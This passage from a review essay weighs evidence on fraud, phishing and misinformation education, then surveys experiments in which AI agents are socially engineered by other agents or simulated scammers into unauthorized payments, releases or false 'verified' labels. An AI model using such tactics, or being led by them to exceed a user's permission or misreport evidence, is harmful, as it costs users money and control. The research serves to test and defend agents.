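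The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts from the emotional-language test, and the reduction was just 0.16 standard deviations. When the researchers mixed in invented posts that used the other four techniques, the effect on sharing disappeared. With real tweets, the video did almost nothing. The real tweets are weak evidence against the lesson, because a computer model had scored them for emotional language, and an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative. Someone could learn the lesson and still share angry tweets about a real injustice. The mixed feed is stronger evidence against the lesson, because those posts came from the original experiments and did contain the technique.

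In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) tested inoculation on a simulated platform with 2,430 people in the UK. Inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts more than tags marking posts as false did. This result was better than Wang and colleagues', and different lessons and posts could account for the disagreement.

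There is hardly any evidence on whether a lesson protects people against techniques it left out. Each group in the video experiments faced only the technique it had learned about. The mixed feed contained four untaught techniques, and Wang and colleagues found weak signs that the video affected engagement with those posts too. But the video had no reliable effect on the technique it did teach, so these signs are a poor basis for expecting protection to spread to other techniques.

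### How long the lessons last

The effects fade, as those of fraud lessons do. Bad News has had detectable effects for up to 13 weeks, but only when players got regular reminders. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) compared texts, videos and games in what Neuroscience News describes as five experiments with more than 11,000 participants. Texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the game's effects faded faster. Booster lessons designed to strengthen memory helped the effects last longer. The comparison with the game is less certain because more people dropped out of that experiment than the researchers had expected, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

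If forgetting is the main problem, a reminder of the technique should help more than another warning that misinformation is dangerous. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* offers some support for this. Players got better at recognizing misinformation over five days, though the improvement was gone by the follow-up. Increases in persuasion knowledge accounted for the improvement, while a greater sense of threat did not. But the measures of persuasion knowledge and recognition overlap, since a person who sees what a post is trying to do has nearly recognized it as misinformation.

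### Playing the part of a language model

A lesson can also explain how a persuader works instead of listing its tactics. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried this with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In their 15-minute tutorial, people act as a model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose which of two answers would earn a higher reward. Along the way, they see manipulative examples, produce weight-loss messages that appeal to logic and credibility, and learn how models use emotion and personal details to persuade.

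About half of the experiment's 274 American participants took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means and for no stated cause, and one helped book a hotel while favoring "featured" options. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

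| AI agent | After the history video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The tutorial made people harder to persuade overall, by 11 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The result is statistically significant only after adjusting for people's backgrounds, and then barely (p = 0.045). None of the three differences is significant on its own. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

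The charity lost about as many donors as the malicious agent lost victims, and Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may make people resist persuasion in general, whether it is honest or manipulative. The amounts pledged look more encouraging: including people who gave nothing, the average pledge to the charity was about $47 after the video and $50 after the tutorial, while the average for the malicious agent fell from about $20 to $11. However, only 11 people in each group paid the malicious agent anything, so the drop could have disappeared if a few participants had chosen differently.

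Recognition doesn't seem to explain the drop in persuasion. People who took the tutorial rated their understanding of AI higher, but they felt hardly any more able to notice AI influencing them (5.53 against 5.42 on a seven-point scale) or to prevent it (5.50 against 5.37). People with higher AI literacy scores were no less likely to be persuaded. Those who more often practiced persuasion at work, by selling, negotiating or promoting ideas, were more likely to be persuaded by the AI agent.

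## Trials of fraud and phishing education

American consumers reported a record $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, according to the Star-Telegram's *Vanguard drops chilling scam warning for every investor*. Banks, employers and government agencies try to reduce such losses with warnings and courses, but researchers have tested few of them. Hanoch and colleagues (2026), in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review of fraud research, describe psychological work on prevention as just emerging. Far more studies have tested fraud education under controlled conditions than in everyday life. Participants' tasks ranged from rating an imaginary investment to dealing with a real swindler's letter.

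### A three-minute lesson on five tactics

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested a short lesson on 1,976 adults from a nationally representative US panel. They randomly assigned each person to a three-minute video, a text with the same information, or no lesson. The lesson covered five tactics common in investment fraud: phantom riches (promises of enormous returns), source credibility (posing as an expert, a form of false authority), social consensus (another name for social proof), scarcity, and reciprocity.

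Everyone then read three investment pitches. Two were lightly adapted from real frauds and used several of the tactics. The third was an honest pitch copied word for word from a large brokerage firm. People rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest if they had the money. They also divided 20 balls, each representing a 5 percent chance, among five possible outcomes, from losing most or all of their money to making a lot. This second measure helps to distinguish people who distrust a pitch from people who just don't want to invest.

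| | No lesson | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest in the frauds | 5.41 | 3.21 | 3.03 |
| Willingness to invest in the honest offer | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.51 |
| Expected chance of losing money in the frauds | 28.8% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| Expected chance of losing money in the honest offer | 32.4% | 35.5% | 36.4% |

Without a lesson, people slightly preferred the frauds and thought them the safer choice. Both the video and the text lesson reversed this. Interest in the frauds fell by more than two points, while interest in the honest offer fell by 0.34 after the video and 0.63 after the text. The lessons made people somewhat more suspicious in general, but mostly made them better at telling the frauds from the honest offer. The video may be the better format, since the text reduced interest in the honest offer almost twice as much and reduced interest in the frauds only a little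 more.

Hanoch and colleagues describe an experiment in Kenya in which people received tips on spotting fraudulent text messages. They caught the fraudulent messages but also flagged legitimate ones.

The American test was easy because people answered within minutes of the lesson and only one pitch was honest. If that pitch, from a brokerage firm, used none of the five tactics, a learner could have told it from the frauds just by looking for tactics. A harder test would include an honest fund that has a real deadline or quotes a real expert.

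### What was left after six months

Six months later, 1,780 of the participants took a second survey. It repeated the first three pitches and added one new honest offer and two new frauds adapted from Federal Trade Commission cases. Half of the people in the lesson groups were due to get a reminder after three months. The reminder was the same lesson in the other format, so it was text for people who had watched the video and vice versa.

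The effect of a single lesson had almost disappeared. Average willingness to invest in the frauds was 5.8 among people who had no lesson, 5.7 among those who had only watched the video, 5.6 among those who had only read the text, and 5.2 in the reminder group. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Burke and colleagues estimated the reminder group's advantage at 0.55 points, about a quarter of the effect measured right after the first lesson. They found no effect of any lesson on willingness to invest in the honest offers, so the small remaining effect reflected an ability to tell frauds from honest offers rather than general suspicion.

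The results were much the same for the new pitches alone, so people had not just memorized which pitches to avoid. But the new frauds were also investment frauds, and the experiment wasn't designed to test a tactic that the lesson had left out.

The reminder also raised the share of people who answered all five questions on a knowledge test correctly, from 43 to 52 percent. Burke and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge helped people spot the frauds. That is plausible, but the reminder could have improved both knowledge and fraud detection without one causing the other.

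It is less clear that people need a reminder rather than just a more recent lesson. The reminder group took the survey three months after its latest lesson, while the other groups took it six months after theirs. A single lesson three months before the survey might have worked just as well. A fourth group that got its only lesson at the three-month point would have settled this.

Even people in the reminder group were more willing to invest in the frauds (5.2) than in the honest offers (4.6). The frauds promised more, which can still attract people who only half remember the lesson.

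Nearly all of the reminder's benefit went to the two-thirds of participants who scored highest on tests of cognitive ability. In the lowest third, the text seems to have backfired without a reminder. Six months later, these readers put the chance of losing money in the frauds 5.9 points lower than similar people who had no lesson, and the chance of losing most or all of it 4.5 points lower. The text's effect was about as large in the third with the least financial literacy, but not statistically significant. Burke and colleagues found no such pattern for the video.

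The backfire could be a chance result, since the researchers made many comparisons between subgroups. Forgetting could also explain it. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written for the Federal Trade Commission's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, describes an experiment in which older adults heard false claims repeated and later remembered them as true. A reader who struggled with the text might likewise remember that it mentioned high returns and experts, but forget that it was a warning. The group's advice to state what is true ("the government will never tell you to buy gift cards") therefore seems sensible, though nobody has tested whether it would have prevented the backfire.

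### Telephone warnings to past victims

Unlike people who rate pitches in a survey, the participants in a field experiment that Scheibe and colleagues published in 2014 did not know they were in a study. They were 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims, according to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024). *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) notes that the researchers selected them without asking for their consent. They therefore had no particular reason to think that a later call was a test.

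The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes a trial in which elderly volunteers from a call center run by AARP, an organization for older Americans, telephoned participants to talk about fraud. Some volunteers warned about the scam that the participant would later face, and others warned about a different one. A control group answered questions about television instead. Two or four weeks later, a caller told each person that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that, for a $279 fee, his company would help them apply. He asked people only to accept a package containing information and an invoice, whereas a real swindler would have asked for a bank account number.

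The researchers sorted the answers into outright acceptance, skeptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal and outright refusal. Both warnings reduced outright acceptance, but people warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while those warned about a different scam were more likely to accept with skepticism.

A warning about one scam therefore gave some protection against another, but it was weaker. Someone who accepts despite being skeptical still gets the invoice, and the swindler gets another chance to persuade them. Skepticism might still have kept such people from paying, but the experiment could not show this because nobody had to pay.

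Surprisingly, the warning about the same scam worked after two weeks but not after four, while the warning about a different scam still worked after four. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group sees limited evidence here that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. But that doesn't readily explain why people would keep the gist of one warning and lose the gist of the other. The 895 people were spread over three kinds of call, two delays and four kinds of answer, so some groups were small, and the difference in durability may not hold up in a second experiment.

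AARP had tried something similar in 2003 with 119 people whose names appeared on call sheets the FBI had seized from swindlers. Those who got a warning were less receptive to a fraudulent pitch made within the next five days. Neither experiment included an honest sales call or a real charity, so they can't show whether the warnings helped people tell fraudulent appeals from honest ones. For people whose names are on a swindler's list, refusing every sales or charity call may be the right policy anyway.

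### Letters to victims and a message from a bank

Letters are easier to send to thousands of people than telephone warnings, which take volunteers' time. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, conducted with the Postal Inspection Service, of 2,253 past victims of mail fraud. Some received a series of letters, brochures and flyers encouraging them to resist and report mail fraud, and others received nothing. The researchers then observed for four months whether people responded to further mail scams.

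The campaign reduced the rate of repeat victimization by five percentage points. The p-value of 0.029 implies a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. This is still the best evidence that education can prevent real fraud, because people were responding to mail scams in their own homes. However, a count of responses to scams can't show whether people also stopped responding to honest charities.

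A warning that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent to clients over 40 in September 2020 had no detectable effect on fraud. Criminals were calling people and claiming to be from the bank, the police or the tax authorities. The short message, sent through the online banking system, told clients to end any call in which someone asked for their login code, then contact the bank. Jensen and colleagues compared older clients with younger ones, who mostly didn't get the message. They used the 247 fraud cases involving more than about $150 that the bank had recorded in the six months before and after the message, along with a sample of 1,200 other clients.

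The message fitted the problem well, since 149 of the 247 cases involved criminals who had persuaded people by telephone to reveal their login details. But this wasn't a randomized trial, and with only 247 cases, chance could easily have hidden a drop of a third if the cases had been evenly divided between the two age groups and the two periods. The raw figures show no sign of such a drop, however, since the proportion of victims rose more among the older clients after the message than among the younger ones.

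Perhaps few clients read the message, or few remembered it by the time a criminal called. One of the bank's fraud experts also suggested that it is odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank, and that the clients who respect the bank enough to heed its warning may be the most inclined to believe an impostor.

Unlike this message, the postal campaign went to people who had already lost money, used several mailings, and addressed the weaknesses that lead people to answer scams. Any of these differences could explain why it did better.

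### Phishing training at work

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email to get the recipient to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Showing people that they have just been fooled worked well with students and advertisements, and these employers are using the same method at work.

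*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center divided them at random into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either a page of advice or a question-and-answer exercise, which was either general or adapted to the email that had fooled them.

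Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference than training did. A message about an Outlook password was clicked by 1.8 percent of recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy by 30.8 percent. Training made no clear difference for the vacation email, with click rates of 31.0 percent in the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in the trained groups. It had its largest effect on a warning about a compromised login account, which 3.4 percent of the control group and about 1.1 percent of the trained groups clicked.

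Trained employees did no better than the control group on the Outlook password message, a textbook example of phishing. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that training works on textbook phishing and fails on emails that look like ordinary office business. The email about vacations is hard to defend against because employees need to read real messages about vacation policy, and the trial didn't record whether training made them ignore any real messages.

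The 1.7-point difference is a fair measure of the program as a whole, but it understates the effect of the training on people who received it, because only those who clicked on an email saw any. Fewer than 10 percent clicked in the first month. By the end of the trial 56 percent had clicked at least once, many for the first time in the later months. If, for example, a third of a group had been trained at a typical point in the trial, a 1.7-point difference across the whole group would mean a difference of about 5 points among those trained.

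In more than half of all training sessions, the employee left the page within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. In the laboratory studies that made this kind of training look promising, volunteers might spend 15 minutes on it.

People who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who received one and didn't complete it. Ho and colleagues accept that people who finish an exercise may be more careful to begin with, but point out that people who finished reading a page of advice did no better than those who didn't, which suggests that the exercise itself taught something. But answering a series of questions takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so the exercise may still select more careful people. However, Hanoch and colleagues report an experiment in which people practiced labeling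 emails and websites as real or fraudulent, with immediate feedback. Practice and written tips both helped at first, but only practice still helped two to three weeks later.

The center's compulsory annual course in computer security did not seem to help. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it nearly a year earlier. This comparison would miss any lasting benefit the course gave everyone, but in other studies the effects of training wore off within months.

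Earlier workplace trials were no more encouraging. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, people who received training after clicking later clicked more often than people who received none. In a later, smaller study, the same team found a slight benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. The reminder that phishing exists may be what helps employees, and the lesson on recognizing it may add little.

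### From stated intentions to real losses

The table compares what the five main trials measured.

| Outcome | Effect of the education | What the outcome leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to invest in a fraud | About 40% lower at once, 9.5% lower three months after a reminder | People had no money at stake |
| Accepting a package from a caller | Fewer outright acceptances | People did not have to pay the invoice |
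| Clicking on a link in an email | 1.7 points lower | In many attacks, the victim would still have to enter a password |
| Responding to mail scams | 5 points lower | How much money people lost |
| Fraud cases recorded by a bank | No detectable change | Frauds that clients didn't notice or report |

The large effect is at the top of the table, where people only had to say what they would do. The trials also differ in other ways, so this doesn't establish that lessons change answers without changing behavior, although the small effects of sponsorship labels on buying intentions might also suggest that. The survey participants had to sit through their lesson before they could continue, whereas employees could close the page and bank clients could ignore the message. The time between lesson and measurement also differed. In the investment experiment, the effect on the same outcome fell from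 more than two points to almost nothing in six months, so forgetting alone could produce much of the pattern in the table.

Each outcome also has its own bias. People probably take more risks with a hypothetical investment because they can't lose anything, but they may also spot fraud more easily because they have just been asked to judge a pitch. A mock call catches people unprepared, but for ethical reasons it has to stop before they pay. Clicks are plentiful and easy to count, though some people who click would notice the fraud on the next page. Education is meant to prevent losses, but these are rare, and victims are often too embarrassed to report them. Hanoch and colleagues cite data suggesting that close to 90 percent of victims don't report to anyone. If a campaign encourages reporting, reported fraud could therefore rise even as actual fraud falls.

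A single trial could resolve some of this by giving the same people a survey and, a month later, a mock call. If those who did best on the survey handled the call no better than the others, researchers would have to stop relying on surveys.

### Isolation, urgency and emotion

People probably respond differently to a swindler's call than to a survey. Participants in the investment experiment could read each pitch as slowly as they liked, and the researchers then asked them how likely they were to lose money, a question swindlers try to keep their targets from asking.

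Hanoch and colleagues recount how Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who sometimes covers financial matters, lost $50,000 to a phone scam. A caller told her about suspicious activity on her Amazon account, then transferred her to a man who claimed to be from the Federal Trade Commission. He transferred her to another man, who claimed to be from the CIA. They knew the last four digits of her Social Security number. They told her there were warrants for her arrest and that her savings would be safe only if she acted at once and spoke to no one. She withdrew the money and handed it to a stranger.

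The callers demanded secrecy, which kept away anyone who, like the observers in the flattery experiments, would have had attention to spare for the callers' motives. The review also describes a dentist whose caller claimed to be a police officer and threatened to arrest him for missing jury duty, which he had in fact missed. He had already bought $400 in gift cards to pay the "fine" and was in line to buy more when a salesclerk took him aside and told him to hang up. He presumably knew that courts don't take gift cards, but he didn't think of it until someone else stepped in. Survey research also suggests that people do better when they have someone to talk to, although people with company may differ from lonely people in other ways.

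Urgency leaves people less time to remember and apply a lesson. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, a 2025 study, cites earlier experiments in which college students were more likely to respond to fraudulent messages that set a time limit. Scarcity may also explain this effect, since an offer can seem more valuable when it ends today.

Strong feelings seem to have a similar effect. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group describes an experiment in which people in a heightened emotional state were more willing to buy falsely advertised products. It also cites work by Daiku and colleagues as evidence that emotion can keep people from recalling and considering an earlier warning. Daiku and colleagues conclude that a warning helps only if people then weigh the message carefully, which is hard to do while frightened. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum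 and colleagues, 2022) reports an AARP survey in which fraud victims listed an average of 4.0 recent stressful life events, compared with 1.9 among other people. Stress could have made the victims more vulnerable, but losing money may also have led them to remember a hard year as worse than it was.

A scammer can counter a warning while the victim is reading it. Some people who bought gift cards for scammers had seen the warnings posted in the store, but the scammers had coached them to ignore these. In another small study, people received a leaflet about fraudulent technical support calls and an ID card holder with a further warning printed on it. Two weeks later, a caller staged such a scam and asked them to enter a number from the back of their ID card, and more than half did.

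Pressure can't explain every fraud. *In their own words*, a Dutch study, asked 393 victims about the fraud that mattered most to them, and 78 percent said they had noticed nothing that pointed to a scam, even in hindsight. Most of the cases that victims described in detail were purchases, such as an order from a seller who never delivered. A buyer may be calm and still have nothing to recognize, so a lesson on tactics would help her little.

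### What a fixed rule adds

People who follow a fixed rule respond the same way whenever a certain thing happens, whether or not they suspect anything. For example, a woman can make it a rule to hang up and call her bank back whenever anyone calls about her money. She only has to remember the rule when the call comes and then follow it, without identifying a tactic, judging it unfair or feeling personally at risk. If she managed each of the two steps 80 percent of the time, she would complete both 64 percent of the time (0.8²), compared with about a third of the time for the five steps in the earlier illustration.

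Following the rule means treating every caller as a possible fraud, but this kind of general suspicion takes little effort. From the second call she learns whether the bank really called, which she could not learn by listening more closely. Cowles could have used the same rule at the first transfer by hanging up and looking up the Federal Trade Commission's number herself.

People often prefer to respond to a possible scam and judge it for themselves. In experiments with fraudulent prize letters, some participants thought they could call the number to see whether the offer was real and, at worst, waste some time. They underestimated how persuasive a skilled swindler can be in conversation. In a field test with a fake government caller, the people who never answered also knew the most about scams, although this doesn't prove that their knowledge kept them from answering.

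The direct evidence for rules is limited but encouraging. In AARP's 2003 research, people who made their own plan for ending a sales call were less responsive to a later staged scam. Telling people to imagine a man in a ski mask at the door whenever the phone rang did not help. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group suggests that people recall an action better if they have pictured themselves doing it. In another field test, people who learned about swindlers' tactics and the value of waiting and checking were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer. Because they learned both, it is unclear which part worked.

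Danish bank clients also received a rule to hang up and call the bank, but it made no detectable difference. Reading a rule once evidently doesn't ensure that people will recall it when they need it. They may remember a plan better if they write it themselves and rehearse it. It may also help to show people what to do when they are making a payment, so they don't have to remember it.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested the second approach with a simulated banking app. Nearly 9,000 British adults completed three payment tasks, one of them fraudulent, and earned money for paying the honest requests and avoiding the fraudulent one. Ordinary warnings about the money they might lose cut the share who fell for the fraud by 18 percent. A version that flagged risky payments and offered buttons to cancel, wait or call the bank cut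 that share by 81 percent. When the fraud came third instead of first, the ordinary warnings lost their effect, presumably because people had grown used to them, but the version with buttons worked even better.

The test favored the buttons because the risky payment was already marked in the app. A real bank has to guess which payments are risky, and it will miss some frauds. The participants also had no one on the telephone urging them to press "continue." Still, a button that offers to save the payment for later gives a nervous customer an easy way out of a conversation she may not know how to end.

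Calling back works best against someone who claims to represent a real organization, and is much weaker against a fraud that builds up slowly. Hanoch and colleagues describe a senior manager at an investment firm who tried a cryptocurrency scheme with a small sum and found that he could withdraw his profits. A month later the swindlers asked for £10,000, and then for at least £100,000. Before sending the larger amount, he checked with a customer service representative, who was part of the fraud, and he eventually lost £300,000. The swindlers used incremental commitment, and they controlled both the website and the staff he relied on for his checks. A rule for such cases would have to apply to the payment instead of the call. For instance, he might have decided in advance never to send more than a month's salary to a new account until someone he had known for years had looked at the scheme.

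## How language models respond to persuasion tactics

Some people now let AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software, pay bills, book travel and answer messages for them. A scammer who wants their money may therefore only have to persuade the model. A model that makes a payment after reading about a false deadline might have paid anyway, so to find out whether a tactic makes a model more likely to comply, researchers need to compare two messages that differ only in the tactic.

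Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that, across 126,000 conversations, using persuasion principles raised compliance with requests that models should refuse from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. This average combines the effects of different tactics. The most detailed evidence on individual tactics comes from an experiment on one small model.

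### An appeal to an earlier agreement

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) ran 1,260 simulated episodes in which one AI agent, the sender, tries to mislead another, the target. The target prepares a short brief about a fictional event or resource, with help from other agents that research, verify and publish. The sender presses the target to mark an unsupported figure as verified, or to request an action the user has not approved, such as releasing the brief to outsiders. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

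The sender could not change the records of what the evidence supported and what the user had approved, so every decision had a right answer. This was not true of the students' doubts about a fictional camera.

Boots tested an appeal to commitment in 60 pairs of episodes. In both versions, the target first agreed to prepare a cited brief and have the evidence reviewed. It later received a proposal to release the brief, along with a false statement that the release was approved. In one version, the target was asked to review the proposal on its merits. In the other, it was told that the earlier agreement supported the release. The target made an unauthorized request, asking to do something its user had not allowed, in 26 of 60 episodes (43.3 percent) without the appeal and in 58 (96.7 percent) with it. In 32 pairs, only the version with the appeal led to an unauthorized request, and the reverse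 never happened, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The briefs themselves were correct in both versions.

This resembles incremental commitment, but Freedman and Fraser's test on people compared those who had agreed to a small request with those who heard only the large one. Boots also ran 60 episodes with no earlier agreement, and the target made an unauthorized request in every one. The agreement alone may have made the target more careful, perhaps because it included a promise to mark claims as verified only when records supported them. These episodes differed from the others in more than the agreement, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it gives no sign that a small agreement made the target more compliant unless the sender cited it as a reason to comply.

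The appeal also replaced the sentence asking the target to review the proposal on its merits. That sentence may have prompted some scrutiny, so part of the 53-point difference may come from removing it. Testing a version with neither sentence would show how much.

Counting only unauthorized requests can mislead because it misses other failures. In another set of episodes, where the target had only acknowledged an earlier message, it made an unauthorized request in 4 of 60. But it never asked the other AI agents to do the research and checking, and in 38 episodes it marked unsupported claims as verified.

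### Why the authority claim made no difference

In the authority test, the sender also falsely claimed an official role, for example by saying that it was the verification coordinator and certified the figure. The claim changed neither outcome. When the necessary record was missing, the target never marked the figure as verified, with or without the claim (0 of 60 episodes in each version). When the user had not approved the release, the target requested it in all 60 episodes of each version.

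The first result is mildly reassuring, because the claim could have raised the rate and didn't. But a true rate of up to about 5 percent could easily have gone undetected in 60 episodes. The second result can't show whether false authority has an effect, since no tactic can raise a rate that is already 100 percent. Both results come from one model and a brief claim to a made-up title, which is far too little evidence to conclude that models resist false authority.

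The target also sometimes made the wrong decision even when it was careful about a fact. It failed to reach the correct final decision in about a fifth of the resource briefs with missing evidence, and in some of these it left the figure marked as uncertain but still declared the brief ready.

### Checking evidence and permission

The target could defend itself by judging whether the sender's message seemed pushy, flattering or dishonest. Or it could set the message aside and check the records to see whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the user's permission covers the action. The answers don't depend on how well the sender writes or whether it is honest about who it is, because a genuine research service has no more right than an impostor to approve a release.

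Boots tested this on 80 tasks, each with an honest version and an attack version. In half of the honest tasks, the user had approved an action that the target was supposed to request, so an AI agent that refused everything would have failed those tasks.

| Information given to the target | Unauthorized requests under attack | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's confirmed identity | 47.5% | 80 of 80 |
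| Identity, plus where each claim came from | 76.25% | 80 of 80 |
| Identity, plus the results of evidence checks and instructions on checking permission | 15% | 80 of 80 |

The checks cut unauthorized requests by more than two-thirds compared with identity alone, without reducing the amount of honest work completed. By the standard of the earlier sections, this is better discrimination rather than general suspicion. However, the honest tasks were easier to recognize than honest offers usually are, because the user's permission was written where the target could read it.

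Showing the target where claims came from made it worse, but Boots doesn't establish why. One guess is that listing the sources makes a proposal look well founded, and a small model then treats good support for the facts as permission to act on them.

The successful defense combined several measures, and the experiment doesn't show which ones worked. All of the violations in this test were unauthorized requests, so the defense helped the target respect permissions, but whether the evidence checks help it avoid false claims remains untested. The protection was also uneven, since even with the full set of measures the target made unauthorized requests in 27.5 percent of the event tasks, compared with 2.5 percent of the resource tasks.

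A separate program checked each request against the permission record before anything happened and blocked every unauthorized one. Persuasion had no effect on it because it didn't interpret the sender's message. It works like the fixed rule of hanging up and calling the bank back, except that nobody has to remember it. Its weakness is that someone must write the permission down precisely. An owner who tells an AI agent to "handle my trip," for example, hasn't said whether that includes paying a $300 fee to change a flight.

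### Appeals that look like evidence

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared many more tactics, though less carefully. They showed photographs to 12 small vision-language models, which process images as well as text, and made false claims about the pictures, such as calling a dog a cat. If a model disagreed, they pressed it further in a second message. The messages used 65 tactics, and the table shows how often the models ended up agreeing after some of these tactics.

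| Tactic | Average agreement with the false statement |
|---|---|
| Statistics | 86.5% |
| A specific authority | 77.5% |
| A weak suggestion | 74.4% |
| A vague authority | 72.5% |
| A false technical authority | 45.8% |
| Extreme pressure | 40.0% |
| An assertion of certainty | 29.1% |

Appeals that resembled evidence were generally more effective than open pressure. If this holds up, having models watch for pushiness may not protect them from the appeals that tend to work best. Results for authority appeals ranged from 45.8 to 77.5 percent even within this one experiment, so it would be too simple to say that models yield to authority.

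The ranking is rough because Shah and colleagues did not test the tactics in matched pairs, and the messages differed in more than the tactic. Two pairs of tactics have identical averages and spreads, probably because the same messages used both tactics in each pair. A weak suggestion, which is hardly a tactic, did almost as well as naming an authority. The simplest level of messages got 69.8 percent agreement and the most elaborate level got 62.3 percent, so most of the agreement seems to have needed no sophisticated persuasion.

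Every statement was also false, so the results do not show whether the models judged the statements or would have agreed or disagreed with anything. Five of the models agreed with more than 80 percent of the statements at the first attempt, while the most resistant model agreed with only 3.7 percent.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They asked models for their position on a controversial topic, then gave them a text arguing for the opposite position or a control text without a persuasion tactic. After eight unrelated questions, they asked for the position again. The table shows how often it had changed and stayed changed.

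| Model | No tactic | Authority | Evidence | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 66.3% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 32.7% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 75.0% | 80.6% | 65.8% |

Authority and evidence worked slightly better than urgency in all three models, which fits the finding about photographs. But using a tactic helped only with the first two models, and Llama changed its answer most often when the text used none. GPT-4.1 nano also changed its answer half the time when the text used no tactic, so much of what looks like persuasion in these models may be instability.

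### Whether persuasion affects later work

If an AI agent changes its stated opinion about privacy law, that may do no harm to an owner who only wants a report on diabetes. Jeong and colleagues tested whether persuading an agent on one subject affects how it later does an unrelated job. Before doing web research or writing code, the agent had a persuasive conversation, a neutral one with the same structure, or no conversation.

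| Average per task | No added conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time writing code | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

AI agents spent 56 percent longer on research after persuasion than after neutral conversation, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that persuasion carries over into later behavior. The first column, which covers agents with no added conversation, makes this hard to accept. Those agents worked much like the ones that had gone through persuasion, while agents given neutral conversation differed from both groups in every row. Compared with no added conversation, persuasion lengthened research by only about 15 percent and hardly changed the number of websites. It is at least as natural to conclude that neutral conversation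 made the agents spend less time on research and more on code.

Two other results are evidence against a lasting effect of persuasion itself. The differences were similar whether or not the AI agent had changed its position, and the setups in which positions changed more often did not show reliably larger effects on later work.

Behavior did change when the researchers skipped the conversation and told each AI agent what it believed. Agents told that they held the position averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those told that they rejected it. The persuasive conversation, by contrast, had raised searching relative to neutral talk, so the two experiments don't show the same effect. The evidence that persuasion has a special influence is weak. But earlier conversation evidently can influence later work, so owners might reasonably give important jobs to an AI agent with no conversation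 history.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small models, which are cheap to run thousands of times. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including some from leading companies, on simulated scams. Each model ran an AI agent with access to its user's payments, messages and passwords. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, posing as someone such as a relative or an official and following a prepared plan. An attack succeeded if the agent sent money without authorization or gave away sensitive information.

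On the 160 Chinese-language tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9 percent of the time against GPT-6, 18.1 percent against GPT-5.4, 35.0 percent against Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the one Boots used. Rates measured on a small model can greatly overstate the danger for a leading one. But no model was immune, and a low rate on the tasks in one language didn't guarantee a low rate in the other. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose to 43.1 percent on the English tasks, while the rate against Gemini 3.1 fell from 52.5 to 38.8 percent. GPT-6 was tested only on the Chinese tasks.

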